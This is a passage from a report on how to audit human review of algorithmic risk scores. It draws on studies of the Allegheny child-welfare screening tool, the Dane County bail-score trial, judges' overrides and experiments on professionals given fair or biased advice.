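| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Same or lower score | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag | Flag or no flag | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | No flag | 57% |

Staff investigated about twice as many reports when the displayed score was too low (first two rows), so they were not just following the screen. They also seem to have chosen well which reports to investigate. Among the investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

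Staff were also less likely to follow a mandatory flag when it was wrong. The researchers found no clear pattern for other scores that were too high.

### How far staff corrected the errors

The first two rows of the table show that staff used other information, but the wrong score may still have influenced them. A family with an intended score of 18 and a displayed score of 13 usually has a more worrying history than a family with a correct score of 13. Staff would probably investigate the first family more often even without the tool.

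A stricter test compares families for whom the tool should have shown the same result but displayed different scores. Among reports that should have had a mandatory flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen displayed, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the low scores did not mislead them.

However, the errors were not random, because a query that wrongly returns zero can change the score only if the real value isn't zero. The fault therefore mainly affected families with longer records. The same researchers examined this problem in a second paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the family, but neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault.

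Suppose that without any score, staff would investigate 70% of families with an intended score of 18 and 85% of the families affected by the fault, who have longer records. If the low displayed score leads staff to close reports they would otherwise have investigated for 15 in every 100 affected families, that group's rate falls to 70%. The two groups then have the same investigation rate, even though the wrong score changed about one in seven decisions about affected families.

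Fogliato and colleagues therefore compared reports that should have shown the same score, and adjusted for the type of allegation, the time of year and the member of staff. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. For example, if staff would normally investigate 50% of a group of reports, this increase would raise the share to 63%. Once investigated, families with scores that were too low were also more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. This is good evidence that staff noticed many serious cases that the tool had underrated, though they might have noticed even more if they had seen the correct score.

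The evidence on flags that should not have appeared is much weaker, and less reassuring. The second study had only 41 such reports. With so few, the true rate behind the observed 57% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%, so the difference from 66% in the table may be chance. Wrongly flagged reports seemed more likely to lead to an investigation, and less likely to lead to services, than similar reports with no flag. Neither difference met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but automation bias would produce both. Staff may have followed wrong flags less often than correct ones, but still too often. The need for a supervisor's approval could have contributed to this.

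Even where staff corrected errors, they corrected only some of them. They closed about 40% of the reports in the table's first row. Because of selective labels, the county cannot know how many of the children in those reports needed help.

As in the Dutch simulation of OXREC, a "wrong" score here is one that differs from the intended score, which may itself not match the child's real risk. The intended score also measures what courts and agencies do, which is not the same as harm. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page for the public by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defines the current target more precisely, as safety problems so serious that a judge orders the child's removal. If the tool gave a low score to a neglected child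 whom nobody removed, that score would count as correct.

### Why these staff were able to notice

The staff had several advantages. They had heard the allegation, which the tool did not take into account, and could open the correct family records in the county's database. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Under the normal procedure, the caseworker assessed the report and recommended a decision before running the tool, which should reduce the risk of anchoring that the Dutch inspectors saw with OXREC.

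De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff who had never worked without the tool would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of staff at a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than the decisions of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. This gives some reason for doubt, though it does not prove that newer staff would miss more errors. An agency that passed an audit soon after launching a tool could do worse as experienced people leave.

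### Using faults in other systems

Software faults are common, and an auditor can use one to study reviewers without deliberately putting anyone at risk. The method has four steps:

1. Find a fault that changed what reviewers saw, using error logs or the software's version history.
2. Recalculate what the screen should have displayed in each case.
3. Compare decisions on affected cases with decisions on similar cases that the fault did not affect.
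4. Check the results against outcomes recorded by people who did not see the score.

Auditors can study how staff responded to wrong scores only if the agency stored the scores as displayed at the time, not just the corrected ones. Allegheny County could not recreate the faulty scores, so the researchers depended on the stored ones.

Faults are most useful for this purpose when they are unrelated to the people affected. If a server failure gives everyone who applies on a Tuesday afternoon a score of 10, those applicants should be similar to the ones who applied that morning. Studying a fault that affects only families with long records requires the kind of statistical adjustment that Fogliato and colleagues used, and some doubt will remain.

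The fault in OXREC also lets an auditor test whether officers rely on the score. The auditor can calculate both the faulty and the correct score for every offender, and compare officers' judgements before and after the Dutch probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025. For example, some prisoners would be labelled medium risk by the faulty software and high risk by the corrected software. If officers judged 30% of these prisoners to be high risk before the correction and 70% after it, the label probably changed their judgement. If they judged 60% to be high risk in both periods, the label probably had little effect. Offenders whose scores stayed the same could serve as a comparison group, in case officers became stricter with everyone that autumn. This comparison can separate officers who rely on the score from those who would have agreed with it anyway, which an override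 rate cannot do.

A fault shows only how reviewers handle errors of that kind. Allegheny's staff could see the family history that the tool had missed. They might not have noticed an error if the tool had used the correct history but weighted it wrongly. If the fault had also removed the history from their screens, they would have had little chance of correcting the score.

### Comparing staff with a simulation of the tool alone

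Staff can also disagree with a correct score. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied how these disagreements affected the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated. They simulated a policy of investigating every report with a score of 15 or more and closing the rest, then compared it with staff's actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018. They used the corrected scores because they wanted to estimate what a working tool would have done.

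They reported that staff had reduced the gap from 20 percentage points to 9. Soon afterwards the county told them that their data contained errors and sent them a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

| Share investigated, corrected data | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
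|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Simulated tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held, but the corrected data weaken one argument for the simulation. Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 partly because the tool would then investigate about as many children as staff did. In the corrected data, the simulated tool investigates 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% for staff. Some of the difference between the tool's racial gap and the staff's could therefore come from the simulated policy investigating more children overall.

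Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by having their simulated tool select the same share of reports for investigation as staff did. The tool would have selected 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. Staff investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The finding is more convincing because staff had a smaller gap at the same overall rate.

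Another objection is that nobody proposed letting the tool decide alone. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls the simulation "purely theoretical" because the county designed the tool for use under human supervision. The paper is right that the simulation cannot show whether introducing the tool helped or harmed Black families. Answering that question requires comparing the table's first two rows, which are almost the same. But the simulation helps an auditor assess human oversight because it estimates what would happen if staff stopped disagreeing with the tool.

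A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. If more Black children in the reports were in danger, equal investigation rates would leave more of them without help. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the first data, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither could be called more accurate.

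Better data would not fully solve this problem, because an investigation changes the outcome used to judge the decision to investigate. A child is more likely to enter foster care if an investigator visits, so nobody knows what would have happened to the children about whom staff and the simulated tool disagreed.

Staff also assessed something different from the tool, which predicts the risk of foster care within two years. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 staff in 2021 and found that they focused more on immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a caregiver on drugs. In one case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody. The caseworker wanted to close the report because an investigation would have served no purpose. A simple comparison of scores and decisions would count this as a failure to act on a high risk.

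### What later research found

The county has changed the tool since these early studies. In late 2018, it dropped the model that predicted new reports. Staff had considered new reports a poor sign of danger because some people make them out of spite. The county also stopped using records of public benefits and added birth records. The tool now recommends closing some low-scoring reports about older children. For the highest scores, staff see a "High Risk Protocol" notice without a number.

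Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to see how the tool changed staff decisions. Before the tool's launch, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving white children but no Black children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the launch. It narrowed most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, by 6 points, or 65%.

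This result is compatible with the finding that the tool alone would have widened the gap, because the two use different comparisons. The tool gives high scores to a larger share of Black children, so following it in every case would widen the overall gap. Before the launch, staff also investigated Black families more often than white families with the same high score. Making investigation the default raised the rate for both groups and limited how much the rates could differ.

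Cheng and colleagues warn that a mandatory flag may discourage useful disagreement, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit it with limiting human bias. Both could be right, since a rule that stops staff from closing a report out of prejudice can also stop them from closing one for good reason. The 41 wrongly flagged reports are too few to show which happens more often.

The 2026 study covers a longer period than the earlier studies, which may explain why it found an effect when they found little or none. It also found that the county removed fewer children shortly after closing a report about them without investigating once the tool had launched. But the study mainly compares decisions before and after the launch, so another change at about the same time could have contributed to these results. The overall gap widened again in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring reports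 lasted. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Research on child protection elsewhere suggests that the effect of a score depends on its level. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. They rarely changed a decision to match the score. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment at another agency, found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. In Allegheny, the change was greatest at the high-risk end of the scale.

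Legal scrutiny has focused on disability as well as race. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabled members. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, published its own analysis that year. The analysis found higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents.

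One possible cause is that the first version used records of public mental health care. A caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that families with private insurance score lower because they see private therapists, whose records the county does not have. The studies of the software fault cannot be used to test this objection, because their standard for a correct score is the intended score. An auditor could recalculate the scores without health records and count how many families with a disabled member would lose their mandatory flag.

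## The Wisconsin trial that randomised whether a judge saw the risk score

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, planned an experiment that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The county calculated a risk score for people after their arrest, and whether the court official who set bail saw it was random. This avoided a problem in Allegheny County, where a software fault determined which staff saw a wrong score and mainly affected families with long records. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) published the first results of the Dane County trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. They believed it was the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

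### The bail hearing and the score

Shortly after someone is arrested in Dane County, a court commissioner, whom the researchers call a judge, decides how that person can go free until the case ends. A signature bond requires only a promise to return to court, while cash bail requires a deposit before release, so the person stays in jail if nobody can pay. The judge has a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes hears from the defence about the person's job and family.

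The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures funded. It uses age, criminal history and current charges, but not race or sex. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. The calculation adds up points, as Imai (2025) explained in a talk on the trial. For example, a person with another charge pending (1 point), an earlier conviction (1 point) and one missed court date in the past two years (2 points) has 4 points, which gives a score of 4 for missing court. A second formula combines the scores with the county's own policies to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

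Staff calculated the PSA in every case. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not influence the number. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the person's criminal history if the number was even, and no printout if it was odd. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 people from the first year of the trial, using only each person's first case, and followed them for 12 months.

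### How often the judge would have agreed anyway

The main analysis of these data is by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. A preprint of the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the counts behind these percentages:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| People | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
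| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail, everyone | 25.2% | 25.6% |

An auditor with records only of cases in which the judge saw the score would find 75.5% agreement with the recommendation, close to the 78% at the Dutch probation service. When the score was hidden, the judge's decisions still matched the recommendation about 70% of the time, so showing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

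The score seems to have moved some decisions towards cash bail and others towards signature bonds. These changes cancelled out, so the bottom row shows that the judge set cash bail equally often with and without the score. That row could also mislead an auditor into thinking that the score had no influence.

### Why nobody can count all the judge's errors

Greater agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations are good, so Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits an offence or misses court, or set cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

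Court records show the first kind of error but cannot show the second because of selective labels, the problem that also prevents DWP from counting the fraud it misses. Of the 238 people who received cash bail while the score was hidden, 53 committed a new offence. Nobody knows how many of the other 185 would have offended with a signature bond, since jail or the money at stake may have stopped them.

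### Why random assignment still reveals the difference

The auditor can nevertheless find out whether the score increases or reduces the total number of errors. In this invented example, 1,000 people are in each arm of a trial:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new offence | 180 | 160 |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 570 | 580 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

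"Would-be offenders" here are people who would offend if they received a signature bond. The auditor does not know how many there are in each arm, but because people were assigned to the arms at random, this number, T, should be the same in both, apart from random variation.

Of the T would-be offenders in the arm where the judge did not see the score, 180 received a signature bond and T − 180 received cash bail. The other 1,000 − T people were harmless. Of these, 570 received a signature bond and 430 − T received cash bail unnecessarily. Adding the 180 would-be offenders who received a signature bond gives 610 − T errors.

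With the score shown, 420 − T harmless people received cash bail and 160 offenders received a signature bond, for a total of 580 − T errors. Subtracting one total from the other removes T:

(580 − T) − (610 − T) = −30

The score therefore prevents 30 errors per 1,000 people, whatever T is. If T is 200, the judge makes 410 errors without the score and 380 with it. If T is 400, the figures are 210 and 180. The auditor can tell that the score reduces the judge's errors, but not whether the judge makes many or few.

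The general rule is:

change in errors = change in offenders with a signature bond − change in harmless people with a signature bond

In the example, that is −20 − 10 = −30. If unnecessary cash bail is half as bad as an offence, the auditor multiplies the last term by one half, and the improvement is 25 instead of 30. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the same result follows from how many people an organisation accepts and how many of those turn out badly, which many organisations already record. An agency would therefore not need much new data, but it would need to randomise who sees the score.

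### Whether the score helped the judge

Applying the rule to the counts that Imai and colleagues published gives these differences:

| Outcome | Change in error rate with the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.8 points | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New offence | −1.7 points | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| New violent offence | +2.0 points | −3.0 to +7.0 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues used an updated version of the data, in which 18% of people missed a court date, compared with 29% in the earlier version, and adjusted for differences between the people in the two arms. They also found no significant change in errors, either overall or among men, women, white people or non-white people.

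The score may still be useful despite these results. The interval for new offences includes an improvement of 9 points, which would be well worth having, but also a deterioration of more than 5. The trial would have needed about 4,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change with this simple method.

The comparison by sex is less reassuring. The share of people with a signature bond changed as follows:

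| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79% | 84% |
| Men | 74% | 72% |
| White men | 76% | 73% |
| Non-white men | 71% | 70% |

The gap in bail rates between women and men grew from 5 points to 12, although with only 400 women this could be chance. Such a gap is not necessarily unfair, since women may be less likely to offend. Imai and colleagues therefore estimated how the judge treated men and women who would have behaved in the same way. They found signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards higher-risk men. The score appeared to widen the difference in how the judge treated comparable men and women, most clearly when they measured risk by new violent offences. They found no significant effect on racial differences among men, and had too few women to compare by race.

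These estimates require a stronger assumption than the comparison of error rates. The researchers had to assume that their data included everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. But a judge may hear, for example, that someone has a steady job, which the data do not record. The main results changed little when the researchers allowed for some missing information, but the estimates for women became much less certain.

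### What the complete trial found

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covered the full two and a half years. According to its summary, the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new offences, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people committed a new offence with the score available and 27% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

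Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA distinguished risk poorly in Dane County, where people scored as high risk for missing court missed it at a surprisingly similar rate to those scored as low risk. The second is that bail seemed to deter few people. They estimated that about 5% would offend or miss court with a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way with either.

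This second explanation also weakens the measure of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend with a signature bond, even if that person would also offend after paying bail. They acknowledge that their method accounts only for what people would do with a signature bond. If Griffin and colleagues are right, a score could reduce the judge's errors by this definition and still prevent almost no crime. An auditor should therefore report how many offences and days in jail the score prevents, as well as how many errors.

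### Why the score alone can only be bounded

A judge made every bail decision in the trial, but researchers know what the PSA recommended in each case. In the invented example, the judge, without seeing the score, gives a signature bond to 210 people for whom the score recommends cash bail. Of these, 70 offend and 140 do not. Following the score would have corrected 70 errors and created 140, a net increase of 70 errors.

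The judge also sets cash bail for 100 people for whom the score recommends a signature bond. Nobody knows how they would have behaved with one. Following the score would add 100 errors if all of them would have offended, and remove 100 if none would have. Where the judge and the score agree, they make the same errors. Across all cases, the score alone would therefore make between 30 fewer and 170 more errors than the judge.

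The range is wide because its width is twice the number of people in the unknown group. If the judge had been stricter than the score in only 20 cases, the score would have made 50 to 90 more errors than the judge, and the judge would clearly have been better. In the real trial, the unknown group was 9.4% of people when the judge did not see the score, which gives a range about 19 percentage points wide. The range is 15 points or less when the judge saw the score, because the judge then gave a signature bond to more of the people for whom the PSA recommended one, so researchers could observe how more of them behaved.

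Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have set unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. The pattern was particularly strong for non-white people, for whom the PSA's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's when the outcome was a new offence or a new violent offence. The results for missed court dates and new offences were not statistically significant for white people or women. The PSA and the judge generally did not differ significantly in false negatives, meaning signature bonds for people who then offended or missed court.

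The preferred option depends on how much weight each error gets. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better than the PSA alone if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent offences, the judge was better even if unnecessary cash bail was only 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weighting from 0.01 to 100.

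However, these results do not show that the judge was better at telling risky people from safe ones. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge set it for about 25%. Only about 5% of people committed a violent offence, so most additional cash bail must be unnecessary by that measure. Giving everyone a signature bond would probably have led to fewer errors than either the judge or the PSA made. The county could have made the recommendations more lenient without changing the scores. A fairer test of skill would compare the judge with a version of the PSA that recommends cash bail as often as the judge set it, as Fogliato and colleagues did with child protection staff and the Allegheny tool.

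Auditors can use the same method to test a system that nobody has put into service, as long as they can calculate its recommendation for each past case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model, the PSA's inputs and asked it to decide on bail. It also set unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is far less capable than current models, so the result demonstrates the method more than it shows what AI can do now.

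### What the method requires

Besides random assignment, the comparison requires that the score affect people's behaviour only through the decision the auditor is studying, in this case the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Imai and colleagues note that the score might also influence other conditions of release. Suppose the judge sees a high score, grants a signature bond and adds regular check-ins that prevent an offence. The number of would-be offenders would then differ between the two arms, and T would not cancel. The concern is realistic because the county's formula also recommended a level of supervision.

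Defendants could also behave differently because they know their score. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing at which the official called the decision "a close call" and said he would follow the assessment. Hearing this might encourage or discourage a defendant, though the effect is probably small compared with the effect of the bail decision.

The judge's decision in one case must not depend on whether the score was available in another. This is hard to guarantee when the same judge decides cases both with and without the score. After a few hundred printouts, the judge may have learned how much weight the PSA gives to a missed court date, and may apply that weight when the score is hidden. Decisions in the two arms would then become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the effect of introducing the score.

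Imai and colleagues checked whether decisions depended on how many people had a visible score on the previous hearing day. They found no evidence of this, but the test was likely to detect only an effect that nearly tripled the odds of a harsher decision, or a larger one. It also could not detect gradual learning, which would affect both arms. An agency could reduce the influence of earlier scores on later decisions by randomising whole offices or judges instead of cases, but it would need many of them. It could also record decisions for a few months before anyone sees a score.

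The trial covered only Dane County, where few officials make these decisions, and those officials knew that researchers were studying them. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that scrutiny can change how judges use a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed.

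The size of a score's effect also varies between places. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the judge, for example because a release is easier to defend when the algorithm supported it. An auditor therefore cannot assume that officials elsewhere will respond as weakly as those in Dane County did.

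### Whether an agency may withhold a score at random

The obvious ethical objection is that someone might be jailed because of an odd case number. The early counts suggest that this can happen. Among people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail for 14.9% when he or she did not see the score and 11.4% when he or she did. If that difference is real, hiding the score led the judge to set cash bail instead of a signature bond for three or four more of these people in every 100.

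But showing the score can harm people too. When the PSA recommended cash bail, seeing the score led the judge to set cash bail for about eight more people in every 100, some of whom would have caused no trouble without cash bail. Before the trial, nobody knew which arm would be better off. That uncertainty is the usual justification for randomising treatment in medicine, and it applies here as long as everyone still has a full hearing. It no longer applies if early results show that one arm is clearly doing worse, so the agency needs someone independent who can stop the trial.

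Harvard University's ethics board approved the Dane County trial. The law required the judge to consider the risks of missed court dates and new offences, but the judge could reject the PSA's recommendation. Where a law or binding policy requires officials to use a score, as with OXREC, an agency would have to change the rule or obtain an exception before randomly withholding it.

European data protection law is probably not a general obstacle to such a trial, because hiding the score gives the official more influence over the decision. The agency would still need a legal basis for calculating scores that no official will see, and it should explain the trial publicly. Equality law is also unlikely to prohibit using the last digit of a case number to choose whether the official sees the score, though a court could disagree if the score protected people from a known harm.

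A trial is easiest to justify when a score is new, because the people in the comparison group lose nothing they had before. If the Dutch probation service brings OXREC back, it could run such a trial by restoring the score for a random half of cases first and comparing the advice, the court's decisions and later offences between the two halves.

Agencies should also wait for a trial's results before expanding use of a tool. Dane County began providing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, according to the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final results only in January 2024, and its *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use.

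### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

If an agency cannot hide a score, an auditor may be able to use the way courts assign cases instead. Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this to study judges' overrides of an algorithm that recommended releasing or detaining defendants in a large mid-Atlantic city.

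Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would detain, which shows how those people behave when released. For example, suppose an algorithm would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. Three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of that low-score group, and 14%, 16% and 18% of those released, respectively, miss court or commit an offence. Extending this trend to 100% suggests that the rate would be 20% if everyone in the group were released. A judge who also releases 80% of all defendants, but chooses different people and has a misconduct rate of 22%, has done worse than the algorithm.

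This method compares the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate, so a harsh threshold cannot make the algorithm look worse than it is. Angelova and colleagues found that when judges overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

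These skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar people, so an override rate would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

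The method uses ordinary court records and does not require withholding the risk score from any judge. But it depends on extending the line correctly beyond what any judge has done, and on knowing what judges are trying to achieve. The researchers found similar results when they extended the line in other ways and used other definitions of misconduct. The study also cannot show how the judges would have decided without the algorithm, which the Dane County trial measured.

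The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. In Dane County, the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and the comparison penalised them for it. In the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers removed differences in harshness and compared only the choice of whom to release. The second study also shows that an average can hide differences between officials. A trial with only a few officials cannot show whether one in ten is correcting the algorithm's mistakes while the rest are adding their own.

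## Experiments on whether reviewers correct biased advice

An experiment with simplified cases can include hundreds of reviewers instead of the few officials in a trial like Dane County's, and the researchers know which advice is biased because they designed it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one with professionals who hire staff or lend money. Two scholars of public administration ran three in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. The results bear on an argument by Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, that agencies should have to prove human oversight works before relying on it.

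### Hiring and lending with fair or discriminatory advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy play the applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300, and decided how much to repay, with the option of keeping everything. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant would do as an employee or a borrower.

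They used these results to train two versions of an advice system for each task. The fair version used an applicant's age, education, income and score on a short questionnaire, which the researchers called an interview. The discriminatory version also used gender and nationality and gave better grades to men and Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the participants, 460 received no advice, 474 received advice from the fair version and 477 received advice from the discriminatory one. Those with advice saw an overall grade for each applicant and a separate grade for each characteristic. The researchers told them beforehand how the system treated gender and nationality, and warned users of the discriminatory version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants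 earned more if they chose applicants who did more sums or repaid more.

Even when the two applicants' grades differed most, participants chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If decisions that ignored the advice matched it half the time, only about one decision in ten followed it (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55). Participants followed the discriminatory version as often as the fair one, although the researchers had predicted they would follow the fair one more.

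| Average result of chosen applicants | No advice | Fair advice | Discriminatory advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid, actual choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid, always following the advice | | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums, actual choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums, always following the advice | | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without advice, the professionals chose no better than chance, and advice did not improve their choices. They would have earned more by always following the advice. The gain shown in the table is probably too large, because the researchers trained the software on the same applicants it later graded.

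The advice did change whom participants chose. When they decided alone, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, the preference for women disappeared. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the discriminatory version's effect on gender inconsistently. They write in their summary that it created a bias against women, but in one results chapter that it only reduced the bias against men. Among male participants, at least, it turned a preference for women into one for men. Its effect on nationality is clearer. It made participants less likely to choose Italians. This effect was largest among Italian participants, who had not favoured Germans when they decided alone. The fair version did not remove German participants' preference for Germans.

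EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Participants could easily have corrected the bias, because the screen listed the grades for gender and nationality separately and they could have ignored those two lines and used the rest. But they rated the two versions as equally fair.

However, nobody had asked them to prevent discrimination. Gender and nationality helped predict performance in this sample, so the discriminatory version was more accurate and they earned more by following it. The experiment shows that people rarely correct a bias when nobody asks them to and doing so costs them money. An official who is explicitly told to look for discrimination, and gets no bonus for ignoring it, might do better.

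The researchers also tested whether fair advice could make prejudice more effective, but the experiment did not confirm that it does. To see how it could, suppose a manager hires a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man. If she would score 7 and he would score 6, a manager with a perfect prediction will hire him. Without a prediction, the manager might overestimate her at 8 and underestimate him at 5, and hire her. In the experiment, the preferences about applicants that participants had stated beforehand influenced their choices about equally with no advice, fair advice and discriminatory advice.

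### What participants said about the advice

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who repeated part of the task while thinking aloud and then learned how the software had reached its grades. Many put their employer's interests first. Some were willing to accept discriminatory advice if it fitted the company's strategy, and one said "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination by AI.

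They said they rejected advice because they doubted that software could judge an interview or a person's motivation, and because they wanted information that neither they nor the software had, such as a CV or details of someone's housing. They were more willing to trust advice about a car loan than about a mortgage. In group discussions, seven of them also said they would need to see whether past advice had been right. The experiment gave them no such feedback, so they could not learn when to trust the advice.

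The explanations seem to have misled some participants. The software could take account of how characteristics interact, for example that a low income means something different at age 20 than at 50. But the explanation on the screen just listed pluses and minuses. Participants concluded that the software merely added these up, and that they were better at seeing the connections themselves. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that their format encouraged this mistake. Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without one.

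These interviews are useful for finding possible reasons, but the interviewees were volunteers and may not know what influenced them. In the main experiment, participants who said they had relied on the software were no more likely to have followed its advice. The same caution applies to *From satisficing to artificing*, for which Snow interviewed public officials to find out whether they ignored algorithmic tools, deferred to them or combined them with their own judgement. An auditor who asks officials how they use a score should also look at what they decided.

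### Automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands

In the Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2021) distinguished two ways a reviewer can fail: automation bias and selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. They also varied the teachers' ethnic background in the second study and repeated the design with civil servants in the third.

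| Study | Participants | Automation bias | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No evidence | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No evidence | Found, for algorithms and experts alike |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

In the second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

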